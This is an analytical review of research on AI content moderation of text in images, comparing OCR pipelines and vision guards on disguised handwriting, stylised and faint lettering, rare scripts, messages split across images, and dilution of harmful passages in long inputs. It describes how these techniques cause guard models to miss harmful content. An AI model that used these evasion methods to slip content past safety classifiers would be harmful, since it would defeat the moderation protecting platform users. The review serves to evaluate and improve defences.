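Li and colleagues attribute the misses in the first six groups to models misreading the text, and those in the last three to models misjudging it. The rates suggest that both problems can occur in the same group. GPT-5 extracted the message from 18.2% of the pictures with very small text but flagged only 2.0% of them, so it must have passed at least 16.2% as safe after transcribing the harmful words. The gap was much smaller for Gemini on handwriting, where it extracted 44.4% of the messages and flagged 39.2% of the pictures.

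Models most clearly misjudged text they could read when it was disguised as part of an everyday object, such as a stamp or a receipt. Qwen extracted 69% of these messages but flagged only 6% of the pictures, so it read at least 63% of the messages without flagging them. The researchers suggest that training data contains too few examples linking this kind of disguise to harm, but they did not test that explanation separately. The instructions may also have contributed, because they named four kinds of harm and a model that followed them strictly could label any other harmful message safe.

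### A long transcript can pass by accident

These conclusions depend on how the benchmark decides that a model has read a message. According to the published formula, an image counts as read if

C ⊆ T

where C is the set of characters in the harmful message and T is the set of characters in the model's response. A set ignores order and repetition. If the message were "The green umbrella is by the door" and the model wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the formula would count the message as read, because the second sentence contains every letter of the first.

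Such accidents become more likely as the transcript gets longer. If letters are independent and occur at typical English frequencies, a 20-letter transcript has about a 1% chance of containing all the letters of "umbrella", and a 200-letter transcript has about a 94% chance. If the researchers applied the formula as written, the extraction rates for messages buried in other text are probably too high, and some apparent failures of judgement are cases where the model didn't read the message correctly.

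But chance can't explain all of the results. For English messages in long transcripts, the formula would give extraction rates close to 100%, but the measured rates for buried text are between 42% and 63%. The benchmark also contains Chinese, where accidental matches are much rarer because the language has thousands of characters. The researchers could measure the effect of chance by comparing each transcript with a message from a different picture, since any matches would be accidental.

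The formula can also understate how much a model can read, because one wrong character means the whole message counts as unread. In a smaller test of 28 models, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged six of about 13 handwritten pictures but did not pass the extraction test on any of them. It may have read enough of each message to recognise the harm, or it may have reacted to how the pictures looked.

### One prompt and one threshold

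The miss rates come from one set of instructions that asked each model for a yes-or-no verdict. An operator can usually catch more harmful pictures by accepting more false alarms, so a miss rate means little without a false positive rate. Li and colleagues report one for the largest Qwen3-VL, which flagged 1.5% of 1,700 harmless pictures. It flagged only 1.0% of the scene illusions, so there is no sign that it detected them. The researchers give no false positive rate for GPT-5 or Gemini in this test. Gemini may therefore have done better partly because it flags pictures more readily, although its higher extraction rates suggest that it also reads the lettering better.

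The researchers took the harmless pictures from the open web and did not match them to the nine groups, so these pictures might do little to reveal a model that flagged everything handwritten. A better control would use harmless notes in the same kinds of handwriting. In the researchers' tests, a longer prompt and retraining each increased both the number of harmful pictures caught and the number of false alarms.

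The smaller test, which used about a tenth of the images, included models released after GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro missed five of the 13 handwritten messages (38.5%) and Claude Opus 4.5 missed seven (53.8%). With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro's miss rate runs from about 18% to 64%. Both models did much worse on stylised text, where Gemini 3 Pro missed 22 of 23 pictures and Claude Opus 4.5 missed 21.

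### Handwriting

People form and join letters differently, so the same handwritten word can look very different from one writer to the next. Li and colleagues argue that models trained mostly on clean text handle this variation poorly. SmuggleBench includes no standalone OCR engine, but other studies have compared OCR services with vision-language models on handwriting.

*METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested both on 453 images in 29 languages. The table gives character error rates for Microsoft's Azure document service and three vision-language models. The first four rows are based on ten images each.

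| Material | Azure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern English handwriting | 3.9% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Modern French handwriting | 2.6% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Modern Chinese handwriting | 12.3% | 13.8% | 5.0% | 41.8% |
| Modern printed Arabic | 2.7% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 43.0% |
| All handwriting, much of it historical | 49.1% | 31.2% | 28.5% | 59.5% |

GPT-5.1 was nearly as accurate as Gemini on English handwriting but made about eight times as many errors on Chinese. GPT-5's poor result in SmuggleBench may therefore be due as much to the Chinese text as to the handwriting. Separate scores for the two languages would help settle this, but Li and colleagues report only combined scores.

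A good OCR service can nearly match the best vision-language models on neat modern handwriting, but OCR engines vary widely. In *Judge a Book by its Cover* (2025), Azure's OCR had a 3.6% character error rate on English handwriting, and GPT-4o had between 1.0% and 2.7%, depending on the prompt. Tesseract, a widely used free engine, could not produce a meaningful transcript. A platform that relied on Tesseract would therefore send its text classifier almost nothing useful from a handwritten note.

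Messier handwriting is difficult for every system, and for people too. *WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 500 challenging handwritten documents, mostly in Chinese, including letters, prescriptions and calligraphy. On ordinary text, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error rate of 24.3%, compared with 30.1% for human readers and 53.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Specialized OCR models ranged from 38.5% to 91.7%. The human readers had one attempt and no outside help, and formatting differences also raised their error rate. Even so, a model's failure on a messy note doesn't prove that an ordinary user could have read it.

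Results on easier handwriting can be a poor predictor of performance in these cases. *PaddleOCR-VL* (2025), which describes a compact vision-language model for OCR, reported error rates of 11.8% for English handwriting and 3.4% for Chinese. A later version of the model scored 41.5% on WildHandBench, although Baidu developed both the model family and the benchmark.

Models also replace unclear writing with something more plausible. When a writer had copied out a famous poem with two characters in an unusual order, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the standard order. In a personal letter, it changed the word for "prefix" to "parameter". The human readers more often put a question mark where they couldn't read something. A model that makes such substitutions could turn a deliberately misspelt slur into a harmless word, as a dictionary-based recogniser could.

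To measure this tendency, Zhang and colleagues counted an error as driven by expectation if a separate language model assigned the wrong text a higher probability than the right text. Such errors made up 63% to 91% of the models' mistakes and 49% of the human readers'. Tables and formulas lowered the human figure. On ordinary text, which matters most for moderation, it was 67%, compared with 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for the newer PaddleOCR-VL. The examples show a real risk, but on ordinary text these errors don't clearly make up a smaller share of people's mistakes than of models'.

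### Stylised and distorted lettering

Designers may bend a word into a circle, fill its letters with a pattern or turn one letter into a drawing. *Confidence-Aware Ensemble and Long-Word Refinement for Artistic Text Recognition* (2026) distinguishes such lettering from blurred or poorly lit text because the letters are part of the artwork. Enlarging or sharpening the picture therefore may not help a model read the word.

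In *Advancing WordArt-Oriented Scene Text Recognition*, Ye, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often models read stylised English words exactly right, using 1,511 pictures from posters, signs and similar designs. The best general vision-language model they tested read 78.4% correctly, and the best OCR-specialised model read 81.5%. The general models had only about 8 billion parameters each, so larger ones might do better. A recogniser the researchers built for this task scored 90.4%, while an older design similar to the recogniser in Facebook's Rosetta scored 62.5%.

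Training data seems to be a large part of the problem. The main collection of artistic text has only 4,805 training images, far too few to cover the range of styles. When Ye and colleagues added 2 million artificial examples of stylised words to the 3.2 million real examples of text in pictures used to train their recogniser, its accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.4%. Keeping each picture's original proportions, instead of forcing it into a fixed shape, added less than a percentage point.

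Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted only 21.1% of the stylised messages in SmuggleBench, far below these scores. One reason may be that SmuggleBench requires the whole message. If errors were independent, a model that reads 78.4% of words correctly would get all of a five-word message right only 30% of the time, and one that reads 90.4% correctly would do so 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues also tested pictures cropped to the text, so the models didn't have to find it. Many of SmuggleBench's pictures come from people who were trying to evade moderation, whereas a poster designer usually wants the words to be read.

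Conventional OCR services also struggle with decorative writing in other scripts. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues, 2026) compared ten systems on several kinds of Arabic text. The table gives the character error rates of four of them.

| System | Arabic print (119 pages) | Handwriting (10 pages) | Calligraphy (13 pages) |
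|---|---|---|---|
| Datalab | 12.9% | 17.0% | 39.9% |
| Google Document AI | 13.9% | 17.7% | 54.4% |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 14.2% | 17.1% | 61.0% |
| Tesseract | 36.8% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the reference text, so these rates measure agreement with another model rather than with a human transcript. Errors in the reference may partly explain why Azure's rate on print is 14.2% here but 2.7% on the clean news articles that Boillet and colleagues used. The large gap between print and calligraphy appears in all four systems, but the reference is also most likely to be wrong on unclear calligraphy.

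### Small, faint and partly covered text

Shrinking a picture can make small letters illegible to a model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still extracted 40.2% of the messages written in small letters in SmuggleBench, nearly as high a rate as for handwritten messages.

Objects or lines drawn over a word break up the outlines of its letters. People can often recognize a letter from the parts that remain, but Gemini extracted only 22.7% of the partly covered messages and GPT-5 extracted 9.7%.

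Faint text is close in colour to its background, so the edges of the letters almost vanish. None of the three models extracted more than 6.5% of it. This is also the group where it is least certain that ordinary users could read the text. The paper's main text requires every message to be legible to people, but its appendix calls the faint text "imperceptible". As with the hateful illusions, annotators may have noticed messages that most users would overlook. A model that misses such messages lets through much less harm than its miss rate suggests.

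Ordinary wear reduces accuracy far less than these disguises do. In *GlotOCR Bench*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) compared clean images of printed sentences with versions that imitated old documents, with textured paper, worn ink and compression. In the Latin alphabet, the share of sentences transcribed almost perfectly fell by about 14% for GPT-4.1 and about 20% for olmOCR-2, an open OCR model.

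SmuggleBench covers only still images, so it leaves out techniques such as a July 2026 font that hides words in moving dots. People can read the words almost instantly, according to Tom's Guide's *Someone created a 'Ghost Font' that humans can read but AI can't*.

### Scripts that models have rarely seen

A model can miss even undisguised text if it can't read the script. Kargaran and colleagues tested 14 models on short printed texts in 158 scripts and counted a transcript as nearly perfect if at most 5% of its characters were wrong.

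| Model | Latin | Nine fairly common scripts | Other 148 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 82.7% | 7.7% |
| dots.ocr | 91.8% | 78.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 67.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 1.6% |

The nine fairly common scripts include Arabic, Cyrillic, Chinese and Devanagari, which is used for Hindi. The last group includes ancient scripts such as Linear B, which few platforms need to moderate, so its average may understate performance on scripts still in use. But it also includes Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, which tens of millions of people use.

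Telling GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact characters in each picture raised its score by only 0.7 points on average and made no difference for 125 of the 149 scripts tested. Misidentifying the script therefore can't explain most of these failures. The researchers attribute them to a lack of training examples.

Models rarely leave the transcript blank when they can't read a script. Averaged over all 158 scripts, they produced text in the wrong script 68.4% of the time, as when a model transcribes Gujarati as Devanagari, and gave an empty response 6.0% of the time. This is a particular problem for an OCR pipeline because the text classifier receives ordinary characters that have little to do with the picture and may score them as harmless. dots.ocr, a small open model, was an exception and returned nothing 42.1% of the time. A blank transcript from a picture that clearly contains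 text is easier to catch and send to a human reviewer. An operator could also compare the script of each transcript with the languages the user normally posts in.

Training a model on a neglected script helps, but the model can still make many errors. In *FTibSuite* (2026), a general model read 0.1% of Tibetan lines without error before OCR training and 36.2% afterwards. The trained model still had a character error rate of 28%, and unusual fonts and partly covered letters remained difficult.

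A model may also read artificial training images accurately but misread real writing. In *Finetuning Vision-Language Models as OCR Systems for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a conventional recogniser for Manchu, a historical script from north-east China, read 99.8% of artificial words correctly but only 72.5% of words in 218 handwritten samples. Vision-language models trained for the same task lost less accuracy on the handwritten samples. A platform that adds a script to its moderation should therefore include real handwriting in its tests.

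## What happens when the meaning is split across pieces of text or several images?

A moderator can transcribe every word in a post correctly and still miss what the post means. In SmuggleBench, models sometimes transcribed a disguised message and then labelled the picture safe. A moderator can make the same mistake with undisguised text when no single part of the post breaks a rule.

### Where the parts can be

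Suppose again that a platform forbids the harmless sentence "The green umbrella is by the door". A user makes a meme with "The green umbrella" at the top and "is by the door" at the bottom. OCR software returns two pieces of text, and a classifier that scores them separately receives two phrases that are each allowed. Joining them in reading order restores the forbidden sentence, if the software gets the order right.

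If the user puts the two halves in separate pictures in the same post, joining the text within each picture no longer helps. People also split text this way innocently, such as when a long chat takes several screenshots and a sentence can run over from one to the next.

Sometimes the words are complete but their meaning depends on the photograph behind them. In an example from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), the same transcript, "love the way you smell today", is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk.

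A moderation model's instructions can also cause it to pass fragments of harmful text. The moderation prompt in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) instructs the model to judge literal wording and to treat an incomplete phrase such as "You are a" as neutral. This rule is sensible for a whole post, because guessing the missing words would cause false alarms. But a system that applied it to each image separately would pass the first half of an insult, and perhaps the second half too.

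### Judging the fragment, the picture or the post

The table compares three units of judgement for a post with ten pictures, each containing four pieces of text. "Possible" means the moderator receives everything it needs, though it may still decide wrongly.

| Unit of judgement | Sentence split within a picture | Sentence split between pictures | Caption that depends on its photograph | Checks needed |
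|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each piece of text alone | Missed | Missed | Missed | 40 |
| All text in one picture, in reading order | Possible | Missed | Missed | 10 |
| All pictures and text in the post | Possible | Possible | Possible | 1 |

Moderation struggles with small pieces of pictures as well as small pieces of text. In *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025), OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 9% of the small pieces cut from a set of dangerous pictures.

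Judging the whole post requires a model that accepts several pictures at once, but OpenAI's service takes one per request. An operator could place two pictures side by side in one image and check every pair this way. However, *n* pictures form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten pictures need 45 checks. A message spread over three pictures could still get through, and covering every group of three would take another 120 checks.

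Each extra check adds to the risk of a false alarm, as with a long screenshot cut into pieces. If each check has a 2% false positive rate and errors are independent, a harmless post with ten pictures has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm when the operator checks each picture once, and a 60% chance when it checks all 45 pairs. The true figure for pairs would probably be lower, because each picture appears in nine pairs and the errors would overlap, but it would still be too high for routine use.

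When the split message is all text, a cheaper option is to run OCR on each image and join the transcripts in upload order. Researchers disagree about how much to join. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* merges the words in a meme with the text of the post, so the classifier can find a sentence that starts in one and ends in the other. *Detection of Hate and Threat in Digital Forensics* (2026) keeps OCR text apart from cleaner text, so that merging doesn't hide the uncertainty OCR introduces. An operator could score the text both merged and separate, but this would require a second check.

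Attack research from 2026 found that AI assistants can fail to link pieces of harmful text scattered among unrelated material, even when they receive every piece.

### How harmless text dilutes a harmful passage

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how much more easily text guards miss a short harmful passage in a long input. They surrounded harmful passages with harmless Wikipedia text. Across 13 guards, average recall fell from 76% for inputs of 256 words to 64% at 1,024 words and 25% at 32,768 words. Ten screenshots with 100 words each would come to about 1,000 words. The drop over the full range varied widely, from 84% to 69% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and from 86% to almost zero for WildGuard.

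To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, the researchers also filled the input with copies of the harmful passage. Recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Length therefore lowers recall by itself, but recall falls further when the added text is harmless.

The cause seems to be how language models distribute attention. When a model produces its verdict, it gives each token in the input a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In six guards the researchers examined, the harmful passage's total weight shrank by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs, and the models' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank with it. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage, average recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

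An operator can counter dilution by cutting a long input into pieces, checking each one and flagging the input if any piece fails. Chen and colleagues used pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the input's length. This raised the six guards' average F1 on their main test from 0.649 to 0.820, but required more computation. However, each harmful passage in their test was continuous. If half a sentence is in the first screenshot and the other half in the tenth, cutting up the text separates them again.

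Judging small pieces can also increase false alarms. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked Llama 3 8B to judge Wikipedia comments one at a time. It caught 98.4% of the toxic comments, but only 28.4% of its flags were correct. Given how common toxic comments were in the data, it must have wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. When the model received many comments in a numbered list, the share it flagged came closer to the share that was toxic, but it caught a smaller share of the toxic comments as the researchers added harmless ones.

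### Changing only the picture or only the words

Joining text can't help with the skunk caption, because the missing information is in the photograph. Facebook's researchers built Hateful Memes in 2020 to test whether models could combine text and images. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and reduced them to 162,000 distinct memes. Annotators then removed memes with slurs, which a classifier could recognise from the words alone, and rebuilt suitable memes using licensed stock photographs that preserved the meaning.

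For each hateful meme, the annotators looked for a minimal change that made it harmless. They tried replacing only the picture, such as swapping the skunk for roses, and replacing only the words, such as changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell". A classifier that receives only words must give the skunk and roses versions the same label, so it gets exactly one of them right. A classifier that receives only pictures also gets exactly one right when the same skunk appears with the two different captions.

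The finished collection has 10,000 memes. In the test set, 40% are hateful only when the words and picture are combined, and 10% are hateful in their words or picture alone. Another 20% are hateful memes made harmless by changing the picture, 20% are hateful memes made harmless by changing the words, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes.

The best text-only model in 2020 labelled 62.8% of the test memes correctly, and the best image-only model labelled 52.7%, barely above chance. The best model that used both text and images reached 69.5%, compared with 84.7% for trained people. The researchers supplied the captions as text, so OCR errors did not affect these scores, which reflect how well models combined words and pictures.

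Dedicated guard models now reach an F1 of about 0.87 on these memes, according to *SingGuard*. But an overall score can hide failures on matched pairs. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), no model labelled both memes correctly in more than 25% of 1,050 Hateful Memes pairs in which only the picture changed.

The paper also introduces a set of 1,630 pictures with overlaid words, including 457 pairs that use the same picture with different captions. The best rate on those pairs was 35%. One picture shows banknotes coming out of a machine, with the caption "look like a million bucks". A model transcribed the caption and described the banknotes correctly, but it treated the phrase as an ordinary compliment and missed the suggestion of counterfeiting.

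Asking the six open models to describe the picture and the words separately before considering them together raised their scores on the new set by an average of 17.5 points out of 100. On Hateful Memes, the same instructions helped three of the models and hurt the other three, so an operator can't assume that a prompt that works on one set of memes will work on another.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with real photographs and typed text. Models were right about 90% of the time when the photograph, the text and the combination were all unsafe. When only the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. In 34% of the errors on combined inputs, the model had judged the photograph and the text correctly on their own. Models also raised false alarms when an unsafe photograph came with harmless text, such as educational material about historical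 events. Getting better at judging the two together could therefore reduce false alarms as well as misses.

### Pictures that are harmless alone

A post can also imply something harmful through several pictures without a caption. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,434 such sets of pictures, covering seven types of harm. In one example, separate pictures show coloured tablets, a plastic bag, a digital scale and a larger quantity of tablets, which together suggest that someone is packing drugs for sale.

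The researchers took some of the sets from two existing collections of multi-image puzzles and relabelled them. For most of the others, language models wrote a harmful scenario and divided it into harmless-looking parts, and image generators drew each part. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the sets, and the researchers accepted an automatic label only when all three agreed.

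The models often disagreed, so four annotators with PhD-level training also reviewed the sets. Two of them independently examined each set, first looking at each picture on its own and then judging the set as a whole. For a harmful set, they had to name the type of harm and explain it using what the pictures showed. The annotators and researchers discussed disagreements, then revised or removed any set that remained ambiguous.

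The test used 287 harmful sets and 287 harmless ones. The commercial moderation services accept one picture at a time, so the researchers joined each set into one large picture for them. They tested the other models with both separate and joined pictures. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful sets flagged, then the share of harmless sets flagged.

| Moderator | Separate pictures | One joined picture |
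|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 10.5% / 4.9% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | – | 16.4% / 3.5% |
| Baidu | – | 22.0% / 3.5% |
| Tencent | – | 30.0% / 16.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% / 0.7% | 9.4% / 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9% / 3.8% | 40.4% / 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% / 6.3% | 58.5% / 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% / 18.8% | 71.4% / 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% / 32.8% | 64.1% / 9.1% |
| MiShield-8B | 92.0% / 9.8% | 70.0% / 3.1% |

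OpenAI's score is low partly because about 48% of the harmful sets in the full collection concern hate, regulated goods or financial crime, which its service doesn't check for in images. The scores for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude may be somewhat inflated because these models helped label the data.

Joining the pictures made GPT-5.4 catch fewer harmful sets and flag more harmless ones. Gemini and Claude also caught fewer harmful sets, but they flagged fewer harmless ones too, so they may have become less likely to flag anything. The researchers did not test why joining has these effects. One possible reason is that each picture gets fewer pixels, which would make small print especially hard to read.

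The researchers built their own guard, MiShield, by training Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,294 sets, half of them harmful, together with short explanations from a stronger model. Each explanation lists the important objects, describes how they relate across the pictures and gives a conclusion. Training raised the share of harmful sets caught from 44.9% to 92.0%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 3.8% to 9.8%.

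It is less clear how much the explanations contributed. When the researchers removed one part at a time, accuracy was between 88.0% and 90.8%, compared with 91.1% for the full MiShield-8B. But they say they tested a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, whose full version scored only 87.6%. If so, removing any one part improved accuracy.

The training carried over to new kinds of harm. On categories the researchers had kept out of training, MiShield was 86.7% accurate, compared with 63.5% for the original Qwen model. MiShield still missed some harmful content and flagged some harmless content. It took the tablets in the drug example for sweets and passed the set as safe, and it mistook harmless green objects in a straw-lined crate for a landmine.

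MiShield's results are very limited evidence about words in pictures. The models received only images, and the paper does not report how many of those images contain text, though one published example includes handwritten records. A direct test would compare results for sentences shown whole in one screenshot with results for the same sentences split across two or more, using harmless sentences as controls.

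### Whole conversations

In a chat with an AI assistant, the parts may arrive several messages apart. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) found extensive safety problems in 19 models' answers to requests with two to four related images, but did not test moderators. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested moderators on conversations with typed messages and several pictures. Llama Guard 4 flagged 7.7% of the harmful users and GPT-5-mini flagged 60.6%. A guard that the researchers trained on such conversations flagged 91.8%, with no false alarms.

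The lack of false alarms is probably due in part to an easy test. An automated attack system produced the harmful conversations, while the harmless ones came from an ordinary dialogue collection, so the two sets probably differed in many ways besides harm. Nearly every general model in the test also had a precision at or near 100% when flagging users. A harder test would use harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, with pictures like those in the harmful ones.

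## Which design does better in a direct comparison?

KidsNanny, a child-safety system built as an OCR pipeline, beat two vision guards in what appears to be the only published test comparing the two designs on images whose harm lies mainly in the words. Its developers ran the test themselves and published it in March 2026. The test covers only sexual content, and the verdict depends on text in only 44 of the images.

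### A judge that receives only text

In KidsNanny's first stage, an image classifier estimates how likely a picture is to be unsafe, and an object detector finds objects that matter for safety. Together they take 11.7 milliseconds (ms). In the second stage, OCR software extracts any text and passes it, with the names of the detected objects, to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The language model gives a verdict and an explanation but doesn't receive the image itself.

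For the photograph of the café window, the language model might receive "cup", "window" and "The green umbrella is by the door". *KidsNanny* lists only object labels and extracted text as the language model's input, so it probably can't tell whether the sentence is on a card, a T-shirt or a shop sign.

KidsNanny's developers compared it with ShieldGemma 2 and LlavaGuard on 1,054 pictures from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, 683 unsafe and 371 safe. On the full set, KidsNanny was barely more accurate than LlavaGuard, at 81.4% against 80.4%. Team members who had not seen the models' answers then picked out two smaller groups, one with 257 pictures that combine text with other visual content and one with the 44 in which safety depends mainly on the text.

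Neither ShieldGemma 2 nor LlavaGuard was an obvious choice for a test of reading text in images. Google says ShieldGemma 2 isn't meant to catch harm that comes from words and a scene combined, and LlavaGuard did poorly on hateful memes in Ant Group's tests. The developers left out Llama Guard 4, which Meta had released in 2025. They also haven't disclosed KidsNanny's model names, sizes or training data, so outsiders can't rebuild it. They acknowledge the conflict of interest and ask readers to treat the results as a company's own report.

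### The 44 pictures that depend on text

The developers' published recall and precision give the number of false alarms. KidsNanny caught all 25 harmful pictures with a precision of 75.76%, so it must have flagged 25 / 0.7576 = 33 pictures, 8 of them harmless. The same calculation gives the counts in the other rows.

| System | Harmful pictures caught, of 25 | Harmless pictures flagged, of 19 | Time per picture |
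|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | 25 (100%) | 8 (42%) | 122 ms |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 21 (84%) | 14 (74%) | 1,136 ms |
| LlavaGuard | 14 (56%) | 7 (37%) | 4,138 ms |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmless pictures almost as often as harmful ones, so its 84% recall is little evidence of whether it could read the text in them. KidsNanny separated the two groups much better but still flagged 42% of the harmless pictures. Those pictures come from a benchmark of sexual content and may be unusually suggestive, but the result still gives no reason to expect few false alarms elsewhere.

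With only 25 harmful pictures, the exact 95% confidence intervals for recall overlap. KidsNanny's runs from 86% to 100%, and ShieldGemma 2's runs from 64% to 95%.

All three systems judged the same pictures, so their results can be compared picture by picture. KidsNanny caught every harmful picture, while ShieldGemma 2 missed four and LlavaGuard missed eleven. If KidsNanny and ShieldGemma 2 were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same system about one time in eight, which is too often to rule out luck. For the eleven differences between KidsNanny and LlavaGuard, that chance is about one in a thousand. KidsNanny therefore probably does have higher recall than LlavaGuard on pictures like these, though it also raised one more false alarm.

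### ShieldGemma 2's figures contradict each other

On the full set, ShieldGemma 2 missed 44 of the 683 unsafe pictures, a recall of 93.56%. On the 257 pictures with both text and other visual content, it missed 93 of the 155 unsafe ones, a recall of 40%. Those 155 are among the 683, so the two recall figures can't both be right under the same settings.

The same problem appears with the safe pictures. The precision and recall on the full set imply that ShieldGemma 2 passed only 26 of the 371 safe pictures, but it passed 79 of 102 in the smaller group.

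A different threshold or prompt in the two runs would explain this, although the developers say they applied one threshold to the full set. The reported accuracy on the full set also doesn't match the reported precision and recall, which imply 63.1%. It is 64.80%, exactly what a model would score by flagging every picture.

The developers say the fall in accuracy from 64.80% to 54.86% confirms that text in pictures is hard for vision models. The fall does not support that conclusion unless they can explain the contradiction. The contradiction also casts doubt on the result for the 44 pictures, because nobody can tell which settings ShieldGemma 2 was run with in that test.

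### How much the OCR stage contributed

The developers also ran KidsNanny's first stage alone on the full set. It caught 608 of the 683 unsafe pictures and raised 133 false alarms. The complete system, which adds OCR and the language model, caught 610 and raised 123 false alarms.

They did not run the first stage alone on the pictures with text, so the claim that OCR is mainly responsible for the result there is untested. If the first stage had missed 10 of the 25 harmful pictures that depend on text, the second stage would have caught all ten, but it must also have missed at least eight other harmful pictures that the first stage caught, since it caught only two more overall. This is possible if the language model often overruled the image classifier. A simpler explanation is that the classifier had already flagged most of the 25 because of how they looked. Running the first stage on all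 44 pictures would take about half a second and would show which explanation is right.

### Is the OCR pipeline really faster?

Speed is the developers' other main argument. The full pipeline averaged 120 ms per image, compared with 1,136 ms for ShieldGemma 2 and 4,138 ms for LlavaGuard, with all three processing one image at a time on the same graphics card. LlavaGuard also writes an explanation, which adds time whether a model works from pixels or text.

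Newer results show that a vision guard can be fast. The chip company Nvidia built its guard from the same 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 as ShieldGemma 2. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that it takes 76 ms to give a complete answer about a picture and its accompanying text, while Llama Guard 4 takes 118 ms. Faster hardware and software may explain much of the fifteenfold difference from ShieldGemma 2. But an operator can buy faster hardware, so KidsNanny's lead over two particular guards doesn't show that reading pixels directly is too slow.

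Nvidia's guard took 33 ms to check typed input with a custom policy, 43 ms less than it took for an image, though the two timings come from different test sets. Extracting the text with OCR and checking that instead would be faster only if the OCR step took less than 43 ms.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) also measured how much longer models take on images than on text, using posts from the social network Bluesky. With a full policy in the prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B took 0.11 seconds for a post with only text and 0.33 seconds for one with only a single image. Gemma 4 31B, which reasons before it answers, took 0.87 and 1.21 seconds. The image post took three times as long as the text post for Qwen, but only about 40% longer for Gemma, which spends most of its time writing. The text times don't include OCR.

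### Knowing that a picture contains text

KidsNanny can save time by skipping the second stage for pictures that look safe and contain no text. If a share *p* of pictures goes to the second stage, which adds 108.3 ms, the average time is

average = 11.7 + *p* × 108.3 ms

If 30% of pictures go on to the second stage, the average processing time is 44.2 ms per picture. But the paper describes OCR both as part of that stage and as the way to decide whether to run it. The software has to check every picture for text before deciding whether to skip the second stage, and the formula leaves out the time this takes.

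Suppose a check for text takes *d* ms and the second stage can reuse its result. The average becomes

average = 11.7 + *d* + *p* × (108.3 − *d*) ms

| Share sent to the second stage | Cost of the check ignored | 10 ms check | 40 ms check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5 ms | 31.5 ms | 58.5 ms |
| 30% | 44.2 ms | 51.2 ms | 72.2 ms |
| 60% | 76.7 ms | 80.7 ms | 92.7 ms |

The time the check takes matters most when few images contain text. If 10% do, a 40 ms check makes the average processing time more than two and a half times as long. The developers don't report how long their OCR takes on its own, so KidsNanny's real average is unknown.

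One solution is a quick check for text, like the one Facebook used in 2018. *Tool-MCoT* (2026) describes another, in which a small vision-language model learns when an external tool is worth calling. Either takes less computation than running full OCR on everything. But if the check finds 95% of pictures with text, the rest of the pipeline can catch at most 95% of harmful messages on otherwise harmless images.

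*Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a way to save compute on video platforms that receive hundreds of millions of uploads a day. A model that needs little compute filters out what seems low-risk, and one that needs more examines the rest. A first stage that looks only for risky scenes would be worse than one that also reads text, because it could treat a plain screenshot of a threat as being as safe as a screenshot of a recipe.

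### Giving the same model text or pixels

KidsNanny and its rivals differ in size, training and output as well as in how they process text in images. A fairer experiment would give one model the same task twice, once with OCR text and once with the picture. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026) did this with questions about documents. They tested four models from Google and OpenAI with the same prompt and automated grader. The table shows average results when the models received whole documents. The accuracy figures cover documents of up to 50 pages.

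| Input | Accuracy on company support articles | Accuracy on public reports and papers | Cost per 100 questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR text | 63.0% | 57.1% | $1.48 | 3.7 s |
| Page images | 69.8% | 65.6% | $2.78 | 7.0 s |
| Both | 72.3% | 64.2% | $3.51 | 7.3 s |

Images gave more correct answers but took nearly twice as long and cost nearly twice as much. About 94% of the questions about the support articles require visual evidence such as a screenshot or diagram, which gives images an advantage. Detecting a slur in large print requires no such evidence, so images would probably improve accuracy less for plain text than they did here.

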